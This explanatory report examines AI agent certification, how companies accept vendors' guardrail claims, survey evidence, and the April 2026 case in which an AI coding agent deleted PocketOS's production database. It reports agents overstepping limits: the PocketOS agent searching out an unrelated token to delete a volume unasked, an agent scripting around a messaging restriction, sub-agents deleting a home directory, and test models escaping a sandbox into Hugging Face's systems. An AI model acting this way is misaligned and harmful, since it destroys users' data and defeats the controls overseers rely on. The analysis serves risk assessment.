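The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser says the standard's makers present it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Many call for documents, such as a plan for handling a harmful output, and others for technical safeguards or tests.

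The requirements on tool calls are the most relevant to an agent with a payment key. One requires safeguards against tool calls that take unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. Another requires outside experts to test those safeguards at least every three months. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The evidence would include the agent's tool permissions, its transaction limits, the log of its tool calls, and the results of a test in which the assessor tried to get it to overstep. This evidence is much more relevant to the $600 refund than anything in SOC 2.

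*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against the standard, and so has a commercial interest in it. The vendor and AIUC first decide which agents to assess and look for gaps. AIUC then helps the vendor close the gaps and tests the agent with attacks, attempts at unsafe tool calls and questions that might make it invent answers. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. The British certification company BSI also offers the audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

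AIUC-1 makes some safeguards optional that a buyer might assume are required. Vendors can choose whether to include the requirements to send risky outputs to a human reviewer and to let people intervene in real time. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control. A certified agent may therefore issue refunds that no employee has seen. The requirement to test tool calls sets no maximum failure rate.

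Zeltser raises three further problems. First, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify, and with which tools and data. Second, the vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Third, AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of the loss their policies would cover.

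AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates for a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also recommended reassessing the affected parts whenever somebody changes the model, the instructions, the tools, the permissions or the agent's authority over transactions. A shop makes such a change itself when it raises its agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, and the vendor's certificate will not reflect it.

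### Why a certificate can mislead

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the underlying problem with the example of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Suppose half the AI agents on the market are good and worth $1,000 a month to a shop, while the other half are bad and worth $200. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $600. If careful testing raises the cost of supplying a good agent to $700, the vendors of good agents lose money and leave. Once shops realize that only bad agents remain, they will pay no more than $200, even though they would pay up to $1,000 for an agent they knew was good.

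Akerlof discussed several institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certification. A certificate helps if it is much harder for bad vendors to get than for good ones. If both can get it easily, buyers learn nothing from it. Worse vendors may even be more likely to seek it, because vendors with good reputations need it less.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be rated untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe was then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman checked roughly half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which used automated visits to look for harmful downloads and for spam sent to people who had registered. By that measure, 5.4%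 of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements and did not show the same problem.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe checked little, so dubious sites had the most to gain from applying. The study doesn't show that the seals made sites worse. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine, so a visitor who trusted the seal would usually have come to no harm, but was wrong to treat it as a reason for extra trust.

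Edelman also measured something different from what the seal covered. TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices, and a site can fully follow its privacy policy while offering a harmful download. A shop that reads SOC 2 as evidence about refunds makes a similar mistake, even if the audit was excellent.

Edelman's numbers don't transfer to AI agents. A SOC 2 Type II audit covers months of records and is much harder to pass than a lax website seal. AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether the better vendors are the ones applying. Researchers could test this by comparing certified and uncertified agents on a common set of tasks, as Edelman did with websites. Until they do, the spread of AIUC-1 is better evidence of demand than of quality. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a cloud security nonprofit, announced that companies in its public registry of providers could add an AIUC-1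 mark to their listings. The mark makes certified vendors easier to find, but a buyer still has to ask which agent the vendor chose to certify.

### What certificates are good for

SOC 2 and the ISO certificates are still relevant to agents. An agent that handles refunds reads names, addresses and complaints, and its vendor may hold the keys to the shop's other systems. It matters whether the vendor protects those keys, and auditors are reasonably good at judging this. They can see whether staff need a second factor to log in and whether anybody reviews who has access, both of which the shop would struggle to check from outside.

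Certificates also save much repeated work. Without them, every large customer would have to send its own auditors, and small customers would have no audit to rely on. HubSpot can give thousands of customers the same SOC 2 report, along with completed standard security questionnaires. Reviewers who know what the report leaves out can then spend their time on that.

In August 2025, attackers obtained tokens that connected Drift, an AI chatbot sold by Salesloft, to the other systems its customers used. HubSpot found that somebody had used Drift tokens to reach some of its customers' data. The chatbot didn't have to make a mistake, and no content filter would have stopped the attack. Better protection of the tokens might have, and SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors examine that kind of control. But HubSpot traced the problem to the Drift connection, not its own platform. A customer who had read only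 HubSpot's audit report would not have learned how Salesloft protected its tokens.

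## How a claim gets through purchasing and security review

A deployer usually reads product pages, audit reports and questionnaire answers when deciding what an agent may do. In a large company, one person wants the agent, another examines its risks and a third signs the approval, and each can assume that someone else has tested the guardrail.

### From a request to live access

Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a chain with its own security team, and the head of customer service wants an AI agent to issue refunds of up to $200 without a clerk. A typical request goes through a business case, a vendor questionnaire, a risk assessment, a pilot and a move to production, though companies arrange the process differently and small ones skip parts of it.

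The head of customer service is the sponsor, the manager who asks for a project and argues for its benefits. In the business case, the agent handles 3,000 refunds a month, averaging $60 each, and saves $8,000 in wages. If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the chain loses $1,800 a month and still saves money overall. If 5% are wrong, it loses $9,000, which is more than it saves in wages. The sponsor doesn't know the error rate, which determines whether the project is worth doing, and instead writes only that the vendor's guardrails prevent incorrect refunds.

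The security team then sends the vendor a questionnaire. Most of the questions are about encryption, staff access and past breaches, but one is about whether the product has safeguards against unauthorized actions. The vendor answers yes, describes its guardrails in two sentences and attaches its SOC 2 report. The answer is true, but the reviewer can't tell from it where the guardrails sit or how often they miss an unauthorized action. The vendor could offer a claim in place of evidence because the question was only whether safeguards exist.

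Next, the reviewer writes a risk assessment. For each risk, the reviewer estimates the likely harm without safeguards, lists the safeguards, and estimates the harm that remains, which security teams call residual risk. Suppose the reviewer expects 150 wrong refunds a month without safeguards and has read that the vendor's filter blocks 88% of harmful content. If the reviewer applies that advertised rate to the chain's refunds, the estimate falls to 18 a month. This assumes that the filter checks every refund and catches wrong refunds as reliably as harmful content. If only one wrong refund in ten reaches the filter in a form it can recognize, the filter stops about 13 of the 150 and leaves 137.

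An executive, often from outside security, then signs to accept the residual risk. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence, a security vendor. Chief information or technology officers approved agent deployments in about 55% of cases, and security chiefs had that authority at about 16% of organizations. An executive who signs from a summary may see "residual risk: low" and never learn that the rating is based on a product page.

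In the pilot, the agent handles refunds at two stores for six weeks while clerks approve each one. Few customers receive a wrong refund, and the chain declares the pilot a success. But the pilot tested the agent and the clerks together, and the clerks won't be approving refunds in production. Unless the chain counted how often the clerks corrected the agent, it has no measurement of the agent alone and relies on the vendor's guardrail claim instead.

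Even a more careful test can miss problems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing in the previous year and then caused a failure that affected customers. This figure is not a failure rate, because a company with one such failure in 50 launches counts the same as a company whose only launch failed. But it does show that passing an internal test is weak grounds for removing every other check.

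Finally, an engineer issues the agent a production key. If everyone involved believes the guardrails will catch mistakes, the engineer has less reason to spend a day restricting the key to refunds under $200. Permissions set at this point also tend to last. In EMA's survey, only 34.2% of organizations checked an agent's authorization when it tried to act. The others relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they set once and left in place.

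Some access never goes through purchasing or security review. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, commissioned a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in March 2026. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of the workers had used an AI tool without approval, and 57% of those gave a slow or difficult approval process as a reason. Eighty percent said using their own accounts was easier. These workers may have read a vendor's claims, but no reviewer relied on them. A longer security review might not help, because it could lead more people to avoid it.

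### Four shortcuts

No security team can test every product from scratch, so reviewers use evidence that others have already produced. Four common ways of doing this are risky when the product is an AI agent.

**Reviewers accept a certificate instead of testing the agent.** The review form has a line for independent assurance, and the reviewer accepts the vendor's SOC 2 report for it. The auditors examined how the vendor runs its company, so the chain still doesn't know how often the agent will pay the wrong customer. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence, told SecureWorld that confidence in agents is "usually measuring compliance, not cyber". In his account, employees follow a workflow, agree to a list of rules and assume this makes them secure. His employer sells an alternative, but his explanation is plausible. Testing the agent would take staff time and the chain's own refund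 cases, while the certificate is already available.

**A vendor's new agent feature is often covered by an earlier approval of the vendor.** The chain approved its help-desk software in 2022, when the software only stored customers' messages. In 2026 the vendor adds an agent that can issue refunds. The chain already has a contract and a completed security review, so nothing in the purchasing process prompts a new review. The old approval may still be right about how the vendor stores data, but nobody considered what would happen if the software could spend money.

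Old permission settings in Microsoft 365 can become riskier when an organization adds an AI assistant. An employee once had to know where a forgotten salary file was to find it, but an assistant with the same permissions can bring it up in answer to a question. Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 permissions, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organizations with at least 500 employees (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). The survey found that 41% of organizations had left sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, open to all staff. Only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools.

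Existing security checks can also confirm an agent's identity without checking its behaviour. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* describes an agent at Meta that passed every identity check in March 2026 and still exposed sensitive data to employees not authorized to see it.

**Small changes in wording can make an available safeguard count as one that is switched on.** The vendor writes on its page that customers *can* require approval for large refunds, and in the questionnaire that the product *supports* approval. The reviewer records approval as a control, and the executive reads that large refunds *require* approval. Nobody has lied, but the setting is still off. This mistake is easy to make with the products described earlier. AWS's content filters run only where a customer attaches them, and Cursor runs no hooks until somebody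 writes one.

A company can also mistake its own written rules for enforced ones. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of organizations required each agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. A reviewer who read only the policies would have counted both groups as protected.

**Reviewers mistake the model's safety record for the deployment's.** A lab may have tested the model thoroughly, but not with the chain's instructions, refund tool and customers. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, point out that an agent's failure can start in the model, the harness, a tool or the way they interact. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without an error only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).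 A model that scores well on single answers can therefore still often fail to complete refunds.

The record can also go out of date while the deployment stays the same. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and heard that a vendor's update to the underlying model could improve or damage a whole system, even when the team had changed none of its code, prompts or tools. They call this "change nothing, change everything". An approval signed in March may therefore cover an agent that behaves differently in June. OpenAI tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, so a buyer can't reasonably substitute OpenAI's own model tests for that work.

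This shortcut can make a deployment look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that misbehaves in laboratory tests might do little harm in a shop where its only tool issues refunds below a fixed limit.

### Why people accept the claim

The sponsor gets credit if the agent saves money, while other departments may have to deal with its mistakes. A reviewer who blocks the agent disappoints the sponsor at once, but will hear complaints about approving it only if something goes wrong.

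Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* gives some evidence that reviewers are under pressure to approve agents. It describes a survey of 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada, which Censuswide ran for Caylent, a consultancy that helps businesses use AWS. When asked about internal obstacles to agents, 54.5% named security teams, 48% named compliance and risk teams, and only 16% named engineers. A reviewer who is seen as an obstacle can cite a vendor's guardrail claim to justify approving the agent.

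Still, 67.8% of respondents in EMA's survey said that a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped a deployment, which suggests that reviewers don't accept every vendor claim as sufficient. The survey doesn't show whether the delayed projects later came back with better controls or just more paperwork.

The executive who signs also has a personal reason to want the approval file to cite a safeguard. Suppose the chain's agent pays out $40,000 in wrong refunds. An executive who approved it because of the chain's own test will have to defend that test, while one who cited the vendor's guardrails and SOC 2 report can answer that other companies rely on the same documents. The citation helps protect the executive from blame even if the guardrails never checked refunds. An executive who had already decided to approve the agent would still want the citation, so the file is poor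 evidence of what persuaded anyone.

A vendor's guardrail claim is probably more attractive as cover for approving access when nobody clearly owns the decision. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarizes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. The head of security was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of their organizations. One in eight respondents said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't settled who was accountable. Respondents in this last group, which was small, were about twice as likely as those whose head of security was accountable to report having no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. Zeltser infers that many of these organizations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI.

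Vendors have an interest in making approval easy. Okta's *Survey* (2026) concludes from a study of 150 enterprise buyers that companies are eager to automate, but not at the expense of security. Okta presented the results to software vendors with advice on how to respond. Better security would remove the buyers' objection, but a more reassuring product page might also remove it and is cheaper to produce.

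Relying on a vendor can still be reasonable. A vendor may have seen its agent fail in thousands of companies, while a reviewer may have a week and no test environment. If the vendor describes exactly what its safeguard does and the most that can go wrong is a few $20 refunds, repeating the vendor's work would be a waste of money. Reviewers go wrong when they apply the same standard to an agent that can empty an account.

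### What developers say about running risks

Interviews can show motives that a company would be unlikely to write in an approval file. Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations, 15 of whom worked for large technology companies. Some described teams that knew about a danger but were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit the agent's performance. One participant, who works on a commercial coding agent, said the danger was no secret to anybody. To be more efficient, the team works "with our eyes closed" and handles problems as they come up.

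The developer says the team expected trouble and went ahead anyway. The developer doesn't report giving the agent freedom because a guardrail seemed to make it safe, so this differs from the licensing effect. Correcting an exaggerated guardrail claim would probably have changed nothing. This is one person's account, and people who build agents may be more relaxed about the risks than a retailer buying one.

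Participants in the same interviews described safeguards that failed. One described a production agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages but spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend hard controls for high-risk limits, and in a follow-up survey of 80 people who had built such agents, 80.8% rated this approach effective. So these developers broadly know which safeguards are stronger, even if their teams don't always use them.

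Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, each working on an agent for users, for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). They asked each one to rank five risks, then map the causes, consequences and controls for one risk the team had tried to reduce. Developers were more willing to act on a risk if it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. They were more hesitant about safeguards that reduced the product's value, conflicted with a deadline or seemed to be someone else's responsibility.

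The developers also lacked reliable ways to find out whether their safeguards worked. Many wrote limits into the agent's instructions, and one complained that "the constraints are not really constraints". Other controls were firmer, but they often worked by giving the agent less freedom, simpler goals or fewer connections, which made it less useful. A vendor's guardrail may appeal partly because it seems to offer safety without that loss. IBM's developers had more support than most, including an internal AI ethics board, although the researchers didn't assess how well it handled agents. The company's security team once flagged an IT agent that was trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files.

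### What the surveys measure

In several surveys, more respondents were confident about agents than reported having the controls that would justify that confidence. All three sponsors in the table sell products that could provide the missing controls.

| Survey | What respondents were confident about | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence, in SecureWorld | 94% that their agents don't have more access than they need | 32.7% give agents least-privilege access scoped to the task |
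| Syskit, in Poireault | 91% that they can see which agents are active and what they can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Apprize360 for Okta | 95% of executives that they can detect AI acting outside its intended scope | 34% always apply the same security controls to AI as to staff |

EMA's 94% combines 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% of them were confident about access without reporting least privilege (94 + 67.3 − 100). Of all respondents, 38.1% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, nearly 11% let agents have the full permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

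These answers don't always contradict each other. A company might reasonably believe an agent with broad access needs all of it, particularly if the agent does many kinds of work. The last two groups are harder to defend. A manager who deploys a refund agent may be able to open personnel files, which the agent doesn't need. Sixty-five percent of EMA's respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 36% who said they had caught the problem before it did damage.

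The other two comparisons are less direct, because an organization can see what its agents reach without having a formal policy, and it may have good reasons to treat software differently from staff. The Syskit survey checks confidence more directly, though it concerns people's access as well as AI. In that survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a full access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need at least a day.

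Caylent's survey addresses more directly whether safeguards lead companies to grant access. According to Redmond Channel Partner, 98% of the leaders would let agents make production changes autonomously under specific conditions, and 2% said no level of safeguards would make that acceptable. The question is easy to agree with, because the 98% includes even leaders who would insist on strict limits and a tested way to undo every change. All respondents were also already exploring agents. The result suggests that safeguards matter to buyers, but the "specific conditions" could be controls the company has tested itself, and a vendor's claims about them might not be enough.

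In the same survey, 36% of organizations ran autonomous agents in production "within defined guardrails" and another 23.5% had deployed them broadly across engineering and operations, for a total of 59.5%. The broad deployments may also have guardrails, so these figures don't show how many organizations run agents without them.

Most enterprises in a VentureBeat survey on agent security relied on safeguards from their AI and cloud providers. OpenAI's guardrails were the most common, at 51%, and very few respondents used specialist agent-security companies. Respondents rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 on average, yet only a third believed their defences were ahead of attackers using AI, and a clear majority planned to change tools within a year. Satisfaction may partly reflect convenience, since a provider's safeguards come with a product the company has already bought.

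A later VentureBeat article, *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*, reports that 92% of enterprises default to security from cloud and AI providers. It also reports that 65% enforced agents' permissions, 18% isolated their high-risk agents, and only 8% did both. Zeltser's respondents, by contrast, most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, followed by providers' built-in features. The results may differ because Zeltser asked about AI in general and VentureBeat asked about agents. In both surveys, products made specifically for AI security ranked last or nearly last.

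Together, the surveys suggest that many companies use their providers' safeguards and that many are more confident than their reported controls warrant. They don't show that companies give agents broad access because of those safeguards. A company that uses OpenAI's guardrails might have given its agent a key with broad permissions because an engineer was in a hurry.

### Buyers who distrust vendors' safeguards

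Other surveys suggest that many buyers don't believe vendors. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organizations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to adequately protect against hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Most (74%) saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in, and just 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance for agents.

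Despite these doubts, 75% of companies were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some kind of agent. But only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that needed no human oversight, and Gartner names lack of trust in vendors' protections as one of the barriers. If Gartner is right, most of these companies acted roughly as a cautious buyer should, using agents but keeping people involved. One explanation reported by CIO Dive is that trust was low partly because vendors kept changing their branding, pricing and products. The survey is about a year and a half old, and the agents and buyers' opinions may have changed considerably since then.

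Distrust of vendors was still common in 2026. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company in another VentureBeat survey used three platforms for running agents. One reason was that companies doubted vendors' security and permission features and wanted to be able to impose their own. These doubts fit poorly with the high satisfaction scores, although a company can be satisfied with a guardrail as one layer of protection and still not want to depend on it.

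In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this late in the month, and further disclosures described similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. These incidents gave buyers, such as a retailer with a refund bot, more reason for caution, because even the companies with the largest safety teams couldn't always contain their own agents.

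In VentureBeat's surveys, among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share that already let agents make some production changes without human review, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The 56% in August was made up of 32% that already skipped review for certain low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were building towards it.

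The August sample had more people with the final say over AI purchases, but Plumb found a similar fall within that group alone, from 88% to 61%. A more serious problem is that each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so some of the change may come from who chose to answer. The Hugging Face disclosure is a plausible cause, since August's respondents could have read about it, but Plumb cautions that the data don't establish why companies became more careful. The public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development can't explain the fall because it came later, in September.

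At the same time, the share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for evaluating agents rose from 31% to 59%. If that increase is real, companies were using a vendor's tests more while becoming less willing to let automated tests alone decide what went live, which is a sensible combination.

Evidence from later in the year is less precise. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published in September, reports that fear of rogue agents was leading companies to limit what agents could do and which systems they could reach, and to specify when humans had to step in. It also cites a survey of 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research, in which almost 60% used even their most advanced agents for simple, rule-based tasks and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS had published those results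 earlier in the year, so they show that many companies were already cautious before the autumn's debate.

In October, security advisers told Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, that businesses could no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards would meet their needs, especially for sensitive data and access permissions. The advisers sell security services, but they also acknowledged that the labs' tests differed greatly from ordinary business use and that some had deliberately reduced safeguards. A company that cut its refund agent's access only because of the Hugging Face incident would be judging its own deployment by a model's record, this time too pessimistically. The news would better justify checking the agent's permissions.

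### What would show that a claim caused the access

Confidence surveys don't show that a guardrail claim caused anyone to grant access. Confident respondents may have read the vendor's page, tested the agent themselves or never thought about it much. Confidence can also result from granting access, because a manager who has already given an agent a production key has a motive to believe that doing so was safe.

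A written decision would be better evidence if it named a particular safeguard and recorded that the company would have refused access without it. Companies seldom publish their internal approvals, so public bodies are a more promising source. British government bodies publish transparency records that describe the risks of their algorithmic tools and the steps taken to reduce those risks, and American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Such a record might show that an agency cited a vendor's safeguard, but an official may have written it after the decision as protection against later blame, which executives also want. Vendors' customer case studies are weaker still, because they are marketing and are unlikely to feature a customer who turned the agent down.

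An experiment could directly measure how a vendor's guardrail claims affect reviewers' decisions. Researchers could recruit people who review software for a living and give them all the same request from a retailer that wants an agent to issue refunds of up to $200. The request would list the agent's tools, permissions and expected savings. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would also see the vendor's guardrail page. Each reviewer would decide whether the agent may issue refunds on its own, up to what amount, and with what further checks.

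Suppose 30% of the reviewers who didn't see the page allow unsupervised refunds, compared with 50% of those who did. The page has then raised approvals by 20 percentage points. If it never made a reviewer more cautious, 20 of every 50 approvals in the group that saw it would not have happened without it, so the licensing effect is 40%. Detecting a 20-point difference with the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm would take about 90 reviewers in each group. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 350 in each group.

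To test the shortcuts, the researchers could give other groups different evidence in place of the guardrail page. One group might see a SOC 2 report, another the model's safety report, and a third the results from a test of the refund tool itself. If reviewers granted as much access after reading the SOC 2 report as after reading the refund test, they would be treating the two as interchangeable. The researchers could also vary whether the guardrail is switched on in the retailer's settings and see whether anyone notices.

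Reviewers in an experiment don't face an impatient sponsor or risk losing their jobs over a bad decision, so a large company could run a more realistic version on its own requests. Reviewers would record a provisional decision before opening the vendor's safety material, then read it and record a final one. Each change from no to yes would be a possible case of the licensing effect, and the page the reviewer had just read would be a possible cause. Some reviewers might change their minds on a second look anyway, so the company could give a randomly chosen group a neutral product description instead.

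## Production credentials: the PocketOS deletion and similar cases

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor's, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS rented its storage from the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, accused both Cursor and Railway of advertising more safety than they delivered, so the deletion is an obvious place to look for the licensing effect. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X the next day, describes the events in unusual detail. He had already contacted lawyers by then, so he had a reason to stress the vendors' role.

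### From a staging task to a lost database

The agent began with a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. It hit a credential mismatch, where a key or password wasn't the one the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

To do that, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services. The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending requests over the internet, to send Railway a single instruction to delete the volume, which held the production database. The token was valid, so Railway's software carried out the instruction without requiring confirmation.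 The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and new customer since then. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, its payment processor, kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

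Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of April 27 and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days. PocketOS therefore seems to have kept its data but lost a weekend's work and some of its customers' goodwill.

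### Where Railway's account differs

Crane and Railway agree on the main events but disagree about the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be narrowed to a single environment. OAuth also lets outside apps act with permissions the user has explicitly granted. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's site didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

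Narrower tokens did exist, but they might not have saved the database. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, tried creating a Railway token after the deletion. Railway didn't ask for a scope, but set it according to which part of Railway's site the user was in. Even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment, so a token for changing production domains could also delete production volumes. A token restricted to staging would probably have been safe, but it couldn't have managed the production domains. Crane was wrong to say that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, but he seems to have been right that they couldn't be limited by operation, which was the limit PocketOS needed.

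Crane says that Railway stores backups in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure. According to him, the agent's request triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. At least one copy survived, so Crane's first account overstated the loss. But for two days PocketOS couldn't restore any recent copy itself, and Railway couldn't promise to do it either.

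Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also seems to have misjudged his company's safeguards. When Crane alerted him, Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab mentions such tests for Railway's own agent, which works through a fixed set of tools. If Cooper meant those tests, they couldn't have shown what another company's agent would do with a valid token and direct access to Railway's API.

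### The safeguards Crane names

Crane names several safeguards that PocketOS had, or believed it had, and others that he takes from Cursor's public claims.

| Safeguard | What it did on April 24 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, chosen as the best model available | Could only steer |
| Written safety rules from Cursor and PocketOS | Could only steer |
| Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" | Probably not on the route; Crane doesn't say that PocketOS had set any up |
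| A person's approval for privileged operations | Unknown, because Crane doesn't give PocketOS's settings |
| Cursor's Plan Mode, which only lets the agent read until a person approves its plan | Probably not on the route; Crane doesn't say that the agent was in this mode |
| The token's supposed restriction to domains | Did not exist |
| Railway's volume backups | Failed, because PocketOS lost access to them along with the volume |

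The written rules were less specific than Crane suggests. The one the agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A human engineer would probably see that the rule applied even more to a database, but nothing forced the model to extend it that way. Another rule prohibited guessing. Crane himself concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which matches Cursor's description of its rules.

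Crane gives great weight to what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF objects that a language model can't report its reasons like this. The rules were in the text the model was processing, so it could produce a plausible list of violations whether or not the rules had affected the deletion. The answer is decent evidence that the model had been given the rules, but it doesn't reliably show why they failed to prevent the deletion.

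Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had kept Cursor's default settings, which is the most important fact for judging Cursor. According to Cursor's page on agent security, terminal commands need a person's approval by default, and agents "cannot make arbitrary network requests with default settings". The deletion was a terminal command that sent a network request to Railway. If the defaults were on, either somebody approved the command or Cursor's protections failed. But if PocketOS had turned on automatic approval, the command could run without anyone approving it. Cursor may also have meant its promise about network requests to cover only its built-in web tools, in which case agents could still send requests through the terminal.

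The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS had switched the protections off, which is plausible because Crane mentions no approval request. But The Daily WTF's argument is about tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking agents to other software, and the agent didn't use an MCP connection to delete the volume.

Cursor's reference for hooks includes an example that runs a script whenever a terminal command contains "curl". A customer could have used such a script to require approval for the request to Railway. Crane doesn't mention any hooks.

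### The "Destructive Guardrails" wording

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands or tool calls from altering or destroying production environments. This would be the most direct guardrail claim in the case, but the source of the quotation could not be found. The phrase does not appear in Cursor's pages on agent security and LLM safety as they stood after the deletion, or in the article in which Feldstein and colleagues announced Cursor's security partners.

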